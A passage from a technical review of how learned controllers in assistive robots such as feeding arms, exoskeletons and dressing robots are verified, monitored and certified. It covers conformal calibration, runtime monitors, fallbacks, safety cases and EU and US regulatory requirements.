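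Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model never distinguished between the two, rejecting the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. A second encoder can recover such information, as it did in this maze, but no encoder could have recovered the temperature of the wax. The results cover one maze and one world model, so other robots may gain less from a second encoder.

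### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold from recorded examples. Engineers collect unsafe actions that they did not use in training, and the filter gives each a danger score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded scores. In the maze, the researchers used 598 unsafe actions and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. The chance that a new unsafe action scores lower, and so gets through, is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

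This holds for any filter, however poor, because a poor one only blocks more safe actions. After Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice filters to miss about 12% of spills, both the camera-only filter and the one with touch let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

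The calibration assumes that the recorded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new user who moves differently would break this assumption. Huriot and colleagues point out that successive moments of one movement would also break it, since each depends on the one before. The calibration also covers only the quantity that engineers calibrate, which in AnySafe is the similarity between two images. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in V are small enough to apply the same threshold to V.

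The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In the maze, the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15% of those involving the block. Similarly, a dressing robot could meet a 2% limit while accepting every unsafe pull for one user in fifty. Calibrating separately for each user would require enough recorded unsafe pulls from each of them, and collecting that data would be undesirable.

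ACoFi avoids the exchangeability assumption by adjusting its permitted error rate αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Errors make the filter stricter. Over a long run the error rate approaches α, but the errors could all occur at the most dangerous moments, so Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

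Cao and Bansal combine both kinds of calibration, and their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the filter's radius. With their settings for the real arm, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of the first 100 steps. The theorem would allow much worse performance than the filter showed in the tests, so the evidence for the filter is the test results.

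### Proofs that allow for lost information

A proof can handle lost information by covering every physical state that a latent vector might represent. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, divide the latent space into a finite number of regions and draw an arrow from each region to every region that could come next, allowing for bounded errors in the learned dynamics. A starting region passes only if every path from it reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe regions. In the sleeve example, one arrow would lead to a dressed arm and another to an injured thumb, so the pull would never pass. The method remains sound, but it can reject safe actions where the encoder has merged safe and unsafe states.

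Reed and colleagues demonstrated it on several systems, including one with 26 variables under the control of a neural network. Their proof needs:

- complete, noise-free measurements of the system's state
- independent samples of how that state changes from one step to the next
- unsafe and goal regions that are convex, so that every point on a straight line between two points in a region also belongs to it
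- an encoder of a restricted type, which lets the software map those regions into the latent space with guaranteed bounds
- a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be.

These conditions exclude most of the cases where people want latent filters. A camera image does not show the complete state of a sleeve, and a pixel-by-pixel average of two pictures of spilled soup may not look like a spill. The method is better suited to a robot whose state engineers can measure but whose equations they don't know.

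*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses a latent space for written plans instead of camera images. A language model predicts whether a plan obeys a rule and generates an explanation. A model checker provides the correct answers for the training plans. A small network maps each plan and its explanation to a point in the latent space, where a straight boundary separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

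In the paper, "safe" means that the language model agreed with the model checker. A plan that sends a fork towards a closed mouth therefore counts as safe if the language model correctly says that it breaks the rule. RepV uses the distance from a new plan's point to the centre of the nearest cluster to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. The estimate needs calibration plans from the same source as the new ones, and the training labels are only as good as the formal rules and the model of the world behind them.

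Yang and colleagues report over 90% accuracy in each of four driving and navigation settings. At 90%, one verdict in ten is wrong, so running the model checker itself would be safer for a feeding arm wherever a formal rule exists.

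## What protects the user when the robot meets something that was not checked?

A guarantee holds only while its assumptions are true. The feeding arm's proof assumes a command every 0.1 seconds, a camera error of at most 1 cm and a head that moves no faster than 10 cm per second. A runtime monitor is a program that checks such assumptions while the robot works and triggers a fallback action, such as stopping, if one fails. A clock is enough to detect late commands. The camera error is much harder to check because there is no independent measurement of the mouth's position during a meal.

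Engineers can attach a monitor at different points, and each has its own blind spot.

| What the monitor checks | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensor readings unlike the training data | Familiar readings that the network handles badly |
| Internal variables | A latent vector far from those in training | Anything the encoder has discarded |
| Physical effects | A pull of more than 35 newtons on a sleeve | Harm that involves little force |

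### Seven networks that disagree about a jump

The exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues gave no warning when an unusual movement made its estimates inaccurate. Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) built such a warning for a device that assists walking and jogging, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*. During these two activities, the controller estimates gait phase and looks up the matching torque. It treats any other activity, such as climbing stairs, sitting or jumping, as unfamiliar, and the device should then go slack.

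The monitor runs seven similar networks side by side. Each uses the last second of motion and ankle-angle readings to predict the sine of the gait phase for the left leg (l) and the right leg (r). The uncertainty score is the average variance of their answers:

Ψ = ½ [Var(l₁, …, l₇) + Var(r₁, …, r₇)]

Ψ is near zero when all seven answers for each leg are close together. Training pushed the networks towards the same correct answers for walking but not for jumping, so their answers for a jump tend to scatter.

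Nine people supplied the training data by walking and jogging on a treadmill. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 99.5% of the training scores fell below it. They trained the networks without unfamiliar movements because nobody could record them all, but they used some to compare designs. On recordings from three people, the monitor classified 96.1% of one-second windows correctly.

Three new people then wore the working device on an outdoor course. Observers labelled the video to show when assistance was appropriate.

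| Activity | Correct response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Level walking | Assist | 89.4% |
| Ramps | Assist | 96.7% |
| Jogging | Assist | 86.5% |
| Stairs | Switch off | 71.1% |
| Other slow movements | Switch off | 90.7% |
| Other fast movements | Switch off | 86.7% |

The threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of the training data, but outdoors the monitor rejected about a tenth of level walking. Some of those errors occurred when people changed activity.

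The stairs on the course were unusually shallow, and the networks often treated them like a ramp. On ordinary stairs, accuracy was 88.9%. Agreement among similar networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Cao and Bansal found the same with their simulated car on a slippery surface.

Tourk and colleagues also tried monitoring an internal variable. They trained an autoencoder to compress the sensor readings into a latent vector and then rebuild them. Errors in the rebuilt readings did not reliably reveal unfamiliar movements, as they had expected, because standing still is easy to rebuild even for a network that has never trained on it. Measuring how far a latent vector lay from the training vectors worked better on the data used to tune the monitor, scoring 84.9 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On new data, this monitor scored 58.5, while the seven networks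 scored 92.3.

### Switching off in mid-step

The exoskeleton checks its score about 105 times a second. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, one would occur about every two seconds on average. The software therefore uses the median score of the last half-second, which filters out brief spikes but takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a lasting change.

On average, the device withdrew assistance 0.33 seconds after the wearer began an unfamiliar movement, and the belt that pulls on the ankle went slack 0.12 seconds later. The total delay was nearly half a walking stride. In 5 of 11 such transitions, the wearer received mistimed assistance, which lasted 0.29 seconds on average and peaked at about 17 Nm.

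Tourk and colleagues suggest fading the torque in and out to smooth these transitions. But a steady fade from 17 Nm to zero over half a second would add 4.3 newton-metre-seconds of unwanted push (torque multiplied by time). They measured an average of 3.7, so the fade could double the error.

When an exoskeleton goes slack, a healthy wearer mostly loses some help, because their own muscles can still support them. Someone with a weak ankle who has come to rely on the push may stumble. Tourk and colleagues acknowledge that disengaging is not safe for everyone, and they did not measure falls or near-falls. They also warn that the device may classify an impaired gait as unfamiliar. It could then stay off for the people who need it most, unless developers include such gaits in the training data.

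A powered knee prosthesis can't go slack as a fallback, because the knee could collapse under the wearer's weight. It might need to stiffen while the foot is on the ground and swing freely while the foot is in the air. The fallback would then depend on the phase of the stride, but the monitor has just flagged the estimate of that phase as unreliable. A load cell could help by directly measuring whether the leg is carrying weight.

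### Measuring the effect on the body

A monitor that measures physical effects doesn't need to recognise the movement. In *Physiology-informed layered sensing for intelligent human-exoskeleton interaction*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) printed strain sensors on a leg sleeve to measure how the skin near the ankle stretches. Seven healthy people walked in an ankle exoskeleton that gave them small, unexpected pushes, and they pressed a button when they felt unstable. A network trained on other people's data detected 96.4% of these events, most of them within 100 milliseconds.

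That is much faster than the 0.33 seconds above, although the tasks differ. The 96.4% counts only events that the network caught, so a network that sounded the alarm constantly would score 100%. The experiment also didn't test whether an automatic response could have kept anyone steady, only whether the network detected the events.

### Force limits for a dressing robot

A dressing robot can measure the pull on the garment. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, treat up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag and anything higher as hazardous. They based these limits on what seven healthy people found comfortable while an occupational therapist dressed them. The volunteers held their arms in stiff postures typical of stroke.

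When the force exceeds 35 newtons, the robot pauses and asks the user to free the sleeve, tries to free it by moving back, or gives up. In one recorded trial, it paused 5 milliseconds after the force crossed the limit, then took 0.4 seconds to switch to a mode in which the arm yields when someone pushes it. With the user's help, the robot resolved 25 of 31 serious snags, and users chose to stop in the other six. By itself, it resolved 20 of 23. In three trials without any of these controls, the force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons and the participants had to press the emergency stop.

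Only two people took part, both healthy and from the research group. Users could also report pain, which made the robot slow down. If they asked it to go slower than its lowest speed, it stopped. But they had to type their messages, which is difficult with one arm in a sleeve. The team plans to add speech input.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a much lower limit in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, ending a trial if the force passed 18 newtons. Twelve people moved their arms during 264 trials, and the learned policy covered 85% of the arm on average. When people lowered the arm, coverage fell to 60%. The sleeve hid most of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled down harder than people had in the training data.

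A force limit is a useful backup because it still works when the camera cannot capture the arm. But neither 18 nor 35 newtons is an established safe limit for a frail user. Rafiq and colleagues expect to adjust their limits for older people and stroke survivors.

### Updating the chance of a snag

A force limit detects a snag only after the sleeve has caught. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) add a program that estimates what is likely to happen next. They model dressing as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The ten states include "dressing", "possible snag", "asking the user for help", "complete" and "aborted".

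The probabilities depend on the user and the garment, so they are not known in advance. The model represents them as symbols, and a model checker derives a formula for the chance of reaching a given state. While dressing someone, the robot inserts its latest estimates into the formula, which takes far less computing than a new verification. One requirement is that the chance of aborting stays below 10%.

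To update an estimate, the robot combines its starting value p₀ with what it has observed:

p = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) · s

Here k is the number of observations, s is the share of them in which the event occurred, and c₀ sets how much weight the starting value keeps. Recent observations count more towards s than old ones.

Suppose a simplified robot pulls a sleeve on in two stages, from wrist to elbow and from elbow to shoulder. Each stage snags with probability p, and the robot fails to clear one snag in five. The formula worked out beforehand is

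P(abort) = 1 − (1 − 0.2p)²

The robot starts with p₀ = 0.1, which gives a 4% chance of aborting, so it proceeds normally. It then dresses both arms and makes four observations, with no snag in the first two stages and a snag in each of the last two.

1. **Update the probability.** If each observation counts twice as much as the one before, s = (4 + 8)/(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 0.8. With c₀ = 4, p = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45.
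2. **Insert it into the formula.** P(abort) = 1 − (1 − 0.09)² = 17%.

That breaks the 10% requirement, so the robot slows down and reduces its force before the next sleeve. If the two snags had come first, s would be 0.2 and the chance of aborting only 6%, and the robot would not have changed its speed or force. The weighting lets the robot adapt to a user whose arm is stiffening, but also makes it react strongly to two unlucky snags.

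The robot can learn only from events it notices. If its sensors miss a snag, it may record the stage as a success and lower its estimate of the risk. Rafiq and colleagues include undetected snags as a state in the chain, but someone still has to supply a realistic probability for them. The researchers evaluated their formulas over ranges of probabilities and did not run this program on a robot. They also note that the chain leaves out much of the arm's continuous motion.

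### Fast reactions and slow perception

Wu and colleagues combine several safeguards in one caregiving robot. The robot makes an emergency stop when contact force exceeds a preset limit, and a safety filter adjusts its movements to keep it away from people. A language model adds preferences suited to the situation, such as not blocking the user's view of the television.

The robot can respond quickly when someone approaches, because detecting a person takes about 4 milliseconds and the filter's calculation takes less than 1. Building the map of surrounding objects takes about 1.2 seconds and generating the preferences takes about 2 seconds, and the robot does both only once per skill. If a carer puts down a hot drink while the robot is feeding someone, the rules in force may not account for it.

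In simulations, perception errors made the robot break its safety rules and preferences more often. When it fed someone who was watching television, it met all of them 96.1% of the time with its own perception and 100% of the time with perfect information about the scene. When it washed someone in bed, the figures were 65.9% and 73.5%. Many violations remained in the washing task even with perfect information, partly because the robot may break a preference when it cannot satisfy everything at once.

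In the real-world study, five people aged 20 to 26 tried each scenario. They rated the robot safer and more appropriate at a shared meal when it adapted to its surroundings. Such ratings are useful for design but cannot show that injuries are rare.

### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A monitor can also estimate the chance that the robot will still be safe some time from now. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) do this from recent camera images. They tested the method on small and simulated racing cars and a simulated cart that balances a pole, but not on assistive robots.

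The estimates should be calibrated, meaning that among cases given a 90% chance of staying safe, about 90% do. The check groups cases with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with how often its cases stayed safe. Conformal prediction then gives a bound on the difference. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time, and on new data they held 96% to 99% of the time. For the simulated racing car, the average bound was 0.09, so an estimate of 0.95 means a chance between 0.86 and 1. That range is too wide for a robot moving a fork near someone's face.

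Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a monitor can tell dangerous cases from safe ones. If 90% of meals are safe, a monitor that gives every meal a 90% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated but can't identify the unsafe ones. When Mao and colleagues had their predictors label each case "safe" or "unsafe", one of their best for the racing car labeled 18% of unsafe cases safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames.

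The network that judged safety from images of the racing car missed 0.4% of unsafe cases in normal images, but 53% in predicted images that were unfamiliar and badly distorted. Adjusting the network during use, so that it gave consistent answers to altered copies of the same image, reduced the 53% to 7%.

### When a monitor causes more falls than it prevents

A monitor that wrongly stops 1% of steps interrupts a walker every 100 steps on average. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would miss more hazards.

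Whether the interruptions are worth it depends on what a stop does to the wearer. Suppose one step in 10,000 is hazardous and would cause a fall one time in ten. The monitor catches 95% of these hazards, and stopping always prevents the fall. Over 10,000 steps, it prevents

0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 falls

and makes about 100 false stops. If one false stop in 10,000 makes a strong walker fall, those stops cause 0.01 falls, and the monitor is clearly worth having. If one in 500 makes a weaker walker fall, they cause 0.2 falls, about twice as many as the monitor prevents. The same monitor with the same accuracy protects one person and endangers another.

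Tourk and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an exoskeleton less after it unexpectedly withheld assistance on 2% to 5% of steps. A user who loses patience may also turn off the monitor, which removes its protection.

### The fallback needs its own proof

A fallback is another controller that takes over when conditions are already unusual, so engineers have to show from which states it works. A feeding arm moving at 20 cm/s needs 4 cm to brake at 50 cm/s². With the exoskeleton's 0.33-second delay, it would travel another 6.6 cm before braking. To stop 5 cm from a motionless mouth, the fork would have to be at least 5 + 6.6 + 4 = 15.6 cm away when the danger arises. If the danger arose at 12 cm, even a monitor that detects every danger correctly would be too late to keep the 5 cm gap.

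If the user's head is moving forward at 10 cm per second, it covers another 7.3 cm before the arm stops, so the arm may have to back away. But backing away could hurt someone who has already bitten down on the fork. Similarly, a dressing robot that returns to its starting position must first let go of the sleeve, or it will pull the user's arm along.

The fallback should also not depend on whatever has just failed. If the camera has lost track of the user's mouth, a retreat planned from camera images may go wrong. The arm can instead retrace its recent path using only its joint sensors, as long as nothing has moved into the way.

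The robot's return to normal operation after a fallback also needs to be checked. If an uncertainty score fluctuates around its threshold, an exoskeleton may turn on and off several times within a few strides. This rapid switching may be unsafe for the wearer even if walking with assistance and walking without it are each safe.

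## What evidence do safety rules and standards ask for?

A manufacturer with a proof, a monitor and a fallback still has to convince someone else that the robot is safe enough to sell. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, which contains a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The argument is necessary because evidence can be true without supporting the claim. For example, a proof that the feeding arm stays below a certain speed does not show that the fork stops in time.

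### A safety case for the feeding arm

Suppose the claim is that the fork comes within 5 cm of the mouth before the arm stops in fewer than 1 in 100,000 meals. The engineers have set d_min to 11 cm to allow for camera error and head movement. The argument could have five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The distance estimate d̂ is within 1 cm of the truth | A readable variable that testers compare with a ruler | Faces and lighting that nobody tried |
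| The speed command never exceeds 2(d̂ − 11) cm/s | A network proof | Bugs in the verifier |
| If so, and if the head moves at 10 cm/s or less, the gap stays at 5 cm or more | A proof about the motion | Delay and drift missing from the model |
| If the head moves faster, the arm reacts in time | A monitor and tests of its fallback | Movements that the monitor misses |
| Faster head movements are rare | A trial with the intended users | Users unlike those in the trial |

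Dividing the claim in this way can make the trial much smaller than the 300,000 failure-free meals that testing alone would take. Suppose that no head movement exceeds 10 cm/s in 3,000 meals, and that the monitor and fallback handle 300 staged fast movements without a miss. Then fast movements occur in at most 1 meal in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail at most 1% of the time. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Multiplying them gives 1 meal in 100,000, which is the whole allowance and leaves no room for camera errors. A real spasm may also be harder to detect than a staged one.

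No step requires interpreting the arm's 256 latent numbers. Probes and interventions would be useful if a step failed and the engineers had to find out why.

A regulator who accepts such a case is making a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification does not guarantee that a system is safe.

### Which rules apply to which robot

In the European Union, the manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides which law applies. A prosthesis or feeding arm sold to compensate for a disability is normally a medical device. A home robot that fetches and carries is more likely to fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). That law excludes household appliances covered by electrical or radio-equipment law, so a manufacturer might argue that a home robot with Wi-Fi is an exempt appliance.

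Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but following them is often the easiest way to show compliance. ISO 13482 covers personal care and service robots. The 2024 draft of its second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also has a chapter on wearable robots. ISO does not intend the standard for medical robots. Those used for rehabilitation have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78, which excludes prosthetic limbs.

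ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risks and methods related to learned software in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements, but a series called TS 22440 will add some.

The table gives the position in December 2026, or the latest known stage of a draft.

| Rule | Status | What it asks about learned parts | Must someone read the network's internals? |
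|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current; revision at final-draft stage in June 2026 | The 2024 draft has a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions", including verification and validation | No heading in the draft's general requirements mentions it |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Published in 2019 | Its scope does not mention machine learning; the general standard behind it asks for software verification and validation | No stated requirement |
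| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Voting on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026 | Requirements, guidance and examples for AI in and around safety functions | Not settled while in draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of some learned safety functions, records of decisions, a description of data and tests | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Tests against thresholds set in advance, logs, outputs that users can interpret | No, but an assessor may obtain the weights as a last resort |
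| EU medical-device law | In force | Software verification and validation, repeatable performance; no mention of machine learning | No |
| US medical-device rules | Guidance on planned changes final since December 2024 | Test methods for each planned change | No |

Most of these rules concern the robot's behaviour and the manufacturer's process. Surgical robotics specialists Fiazza and Fiorini note that existing safety standards mainly cover the physical side of an interaction, such as pressure and temperature. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key standards lag behind the technology.

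### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Most robot networks are frozen before sale, meaning they no longer learn, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers them. The European Union's explanation of the rule lists opacity and dependence on data among the reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network has both. But the explanation also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", which seems to describe a frozen network.

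Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the law gives no technical definition of the term. An official guide may provide one, but its editors were still drafting it in April, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026).

Some of the law's other requirements come closer to interpretability. Machines designed to evolve and act autonomously must, where relevant, communicate to their operators what they are going to do "and why", in a comprehensible way. The law does not require the stated reason to match the network's computation, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation might pass. The rule also requires explanations only for operators, whom the law defines as people who run, adjust or maintain the machine. A user who steers the feeding arm with a joystick is an operator, but someone whose carer runs the arm may count only as an "exposed person".

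Such machines must also stay within a defined task and movement space. A hand-written limit on the arm's position could meet this requirement without any analysis of the network. Their safety software must record data on its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year. The records are kept only to show compliance when an authority asks for them, so this rule does not give an injured user access to them.

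Authorities can also demand the source code of safety-related software. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". For a neural network, that could be a few hundred lines that define its layers. The network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of weights, which the definition does not mention.

### The AI Act after the July 2026 changes

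The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards were late. It also removed machinery from the Act's direct control. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, the machinery change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

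The Act still applies to medical devices, but the Commission may limit duties that medical-device law already covers equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, and is "deeply concerned" about the deadline, according to minutes from the Council of the EU.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a look inside the network. If an assessor has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check compliance, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. The Act does not specify what the assessor should do with them. This power is not among the provisions that the new machinery requirements must reflect.

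Whether the duties apply can depend on whether the AI counts as a "safety component". The definition covers components with a safety function and any others whose failure endangers people, so it probably includes a network that steers a feeding arm, since that network moves a fork towards a face. The 2026 law's introduction says that AI intended solely for user assistance has no safety function, but introductions only help to interpret EU laws and cannot override their articles. A safety component counts as high-risk AI on this ground only if the product also needs outside assessment.

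A feeding arm could also count as high-risk if it uses emotion recognition, which the Act lists as a high-risk use and defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A network that infers from a user's face whether they want another bite might fit that definition, and the earlier date of December 2027 would then apply.

A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A robot launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years under the older rules.

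### A robot that changes after certification

An assistive robot may need to keep learning because its user's strength, posture and habits change, but a certificate describes the robot as it was when the assessor examined it. If 10,000 feeding arms each adjust their weights to their own users, they will soon have 10,000 different networks. Each arm serves about 1,100 meals a year. If its network did not change during that time, a year without failures would show with 95% confidence only that the network fails at fewer than 1 meal in 365.

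Regulators mostly handle changes to a device by asking manufacturers to plan them in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the future changes, the method for testing and introducing them, and their likely effect on safety. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan may include automatic changes and versions that differ between patients.

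The AI Act does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned and documented it at the first assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it is unplanned and creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover the robot's intended evolution. The robot must also block any change to its own settings that could lead to a hazard.

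When manufacturers adapt machinery to individual users, the assessor examines specimens that represent the range of users. This works for a frame that comes in several sizes, but nobody knows in advance what range of networks years of learning in different homes will produce.

The plan is much easier to check if the robot adapts only a few numbers within fixed limits. Suppose an exoskeleton may adjust its gain between 0.1 and 0.3. For a 70 kg wearer and an estimated moment of 0.8 Nm/kg, the command then ranges from 5.6 to 16.8 Nm, and the clip limits it to 15 Nm. Engineers can prove once that the torque stays within its limit for all permitted gains, and the proof still holds after any later adjustment in that range. If the robot instead changes the network's weights, it needs either a new verification after each update or a separate, fixed safety module like FEARL's.

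The user can change even if the gain range is fixed. Fisher and colleagues propose self-certification, in which the robot checks whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. Engineers would turn the assumptions in the safety case into a model that the robot can consult. The feeding arm could compare the user's recent head speeds with the assumed 10 cm/s and stop offering food if they exceeded it. The robot would not renew its own certificate, and it could check only written assumptions about things its sensors can measure.

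### Should learned parts perform safety functions?

Some engineers keep learned parts out of safety functions. The ISO/IEC report lists this as one option, with conventional safety functions guarding equipment that AI controls. The exoskeleton's torque clip and a feeding utensil that breaks off under excessive force both work this way, and an assessor can examine them without understanding the network. But a force limit acts only after contact, so to keep the fork 5 cm from the mouth, the arm needs a learned part that can distinguish a mouth from a bowl.

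Others accept learned parts if the manufacturer provides statistical evidence and monitors the product in use. The AI Act largely follows this approach. It works for a network of any size, even one that nobody can verify, but it takes a lot of data to show that failures are rare. Fisher and colleagues cite an aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate by testing alone. Assistive robots may not need so strict a target, but their trials are tiny by comparison.

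People who accept learned safety functions still disagree about who should check them. In the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, several industry associations asked the EU to give manufacturers time to adapt by delaying compulsory outside assessment until at least 24 months after the official guide clarifies the requirement. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed the delay. The July 2026 law did not include it, so the obligation still starts in January 2027. Manufacturers' complaint about the unclear wording is reasonable, but a delay would also have postponed compulsory outside assessment for clear cases, such as a safety function that keeps learning at a user's table.

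A third group would require explanation or proof. Fiazza and Fiorini argue in *Design for Interpretability* that surgical robots should be interpretable at every level, with black-box networks used only as temporary aids during development. If a robot injured someone, investigators could then trace the error to a particular decision and assign responsibility. Fiazza and Fiorini also want assume-guarantee contracts between the robot and its user, and independent checks on conclusions the robot draws from data. Fisher and colleagues argue that greater autonomy calls for stronger verification, particularly formal verification.

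Fiazza and Fiorini set out principles but do not test whether interpretable surgical robots have fewer accidents. Applied strictly to assistive robots, their rule would exclude the neural networks that find a mouth or a sleeve in camera images. They also acknowledge that regulators accept a physician's decisions by default but require proof for a machine's, sometimes with a permitted error rate several orders of magnitude lower. Banning a robot for being opaque could leave a user with a tired carer or no help at all.

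Requiring proof is reasonable when the network is small and engineers can state the rule in units, as with a torque limit or a speed rule. Requiring explanations in general is harder to justify, because assessors have no agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful. If regulators require one, they should ask for intervention tests on the internal variable named in the explanation. For the network that finds the mouth, the best available evidence is still its measured error on people like the intended user, along with a monitor and a force limit that does not depend on the camera.
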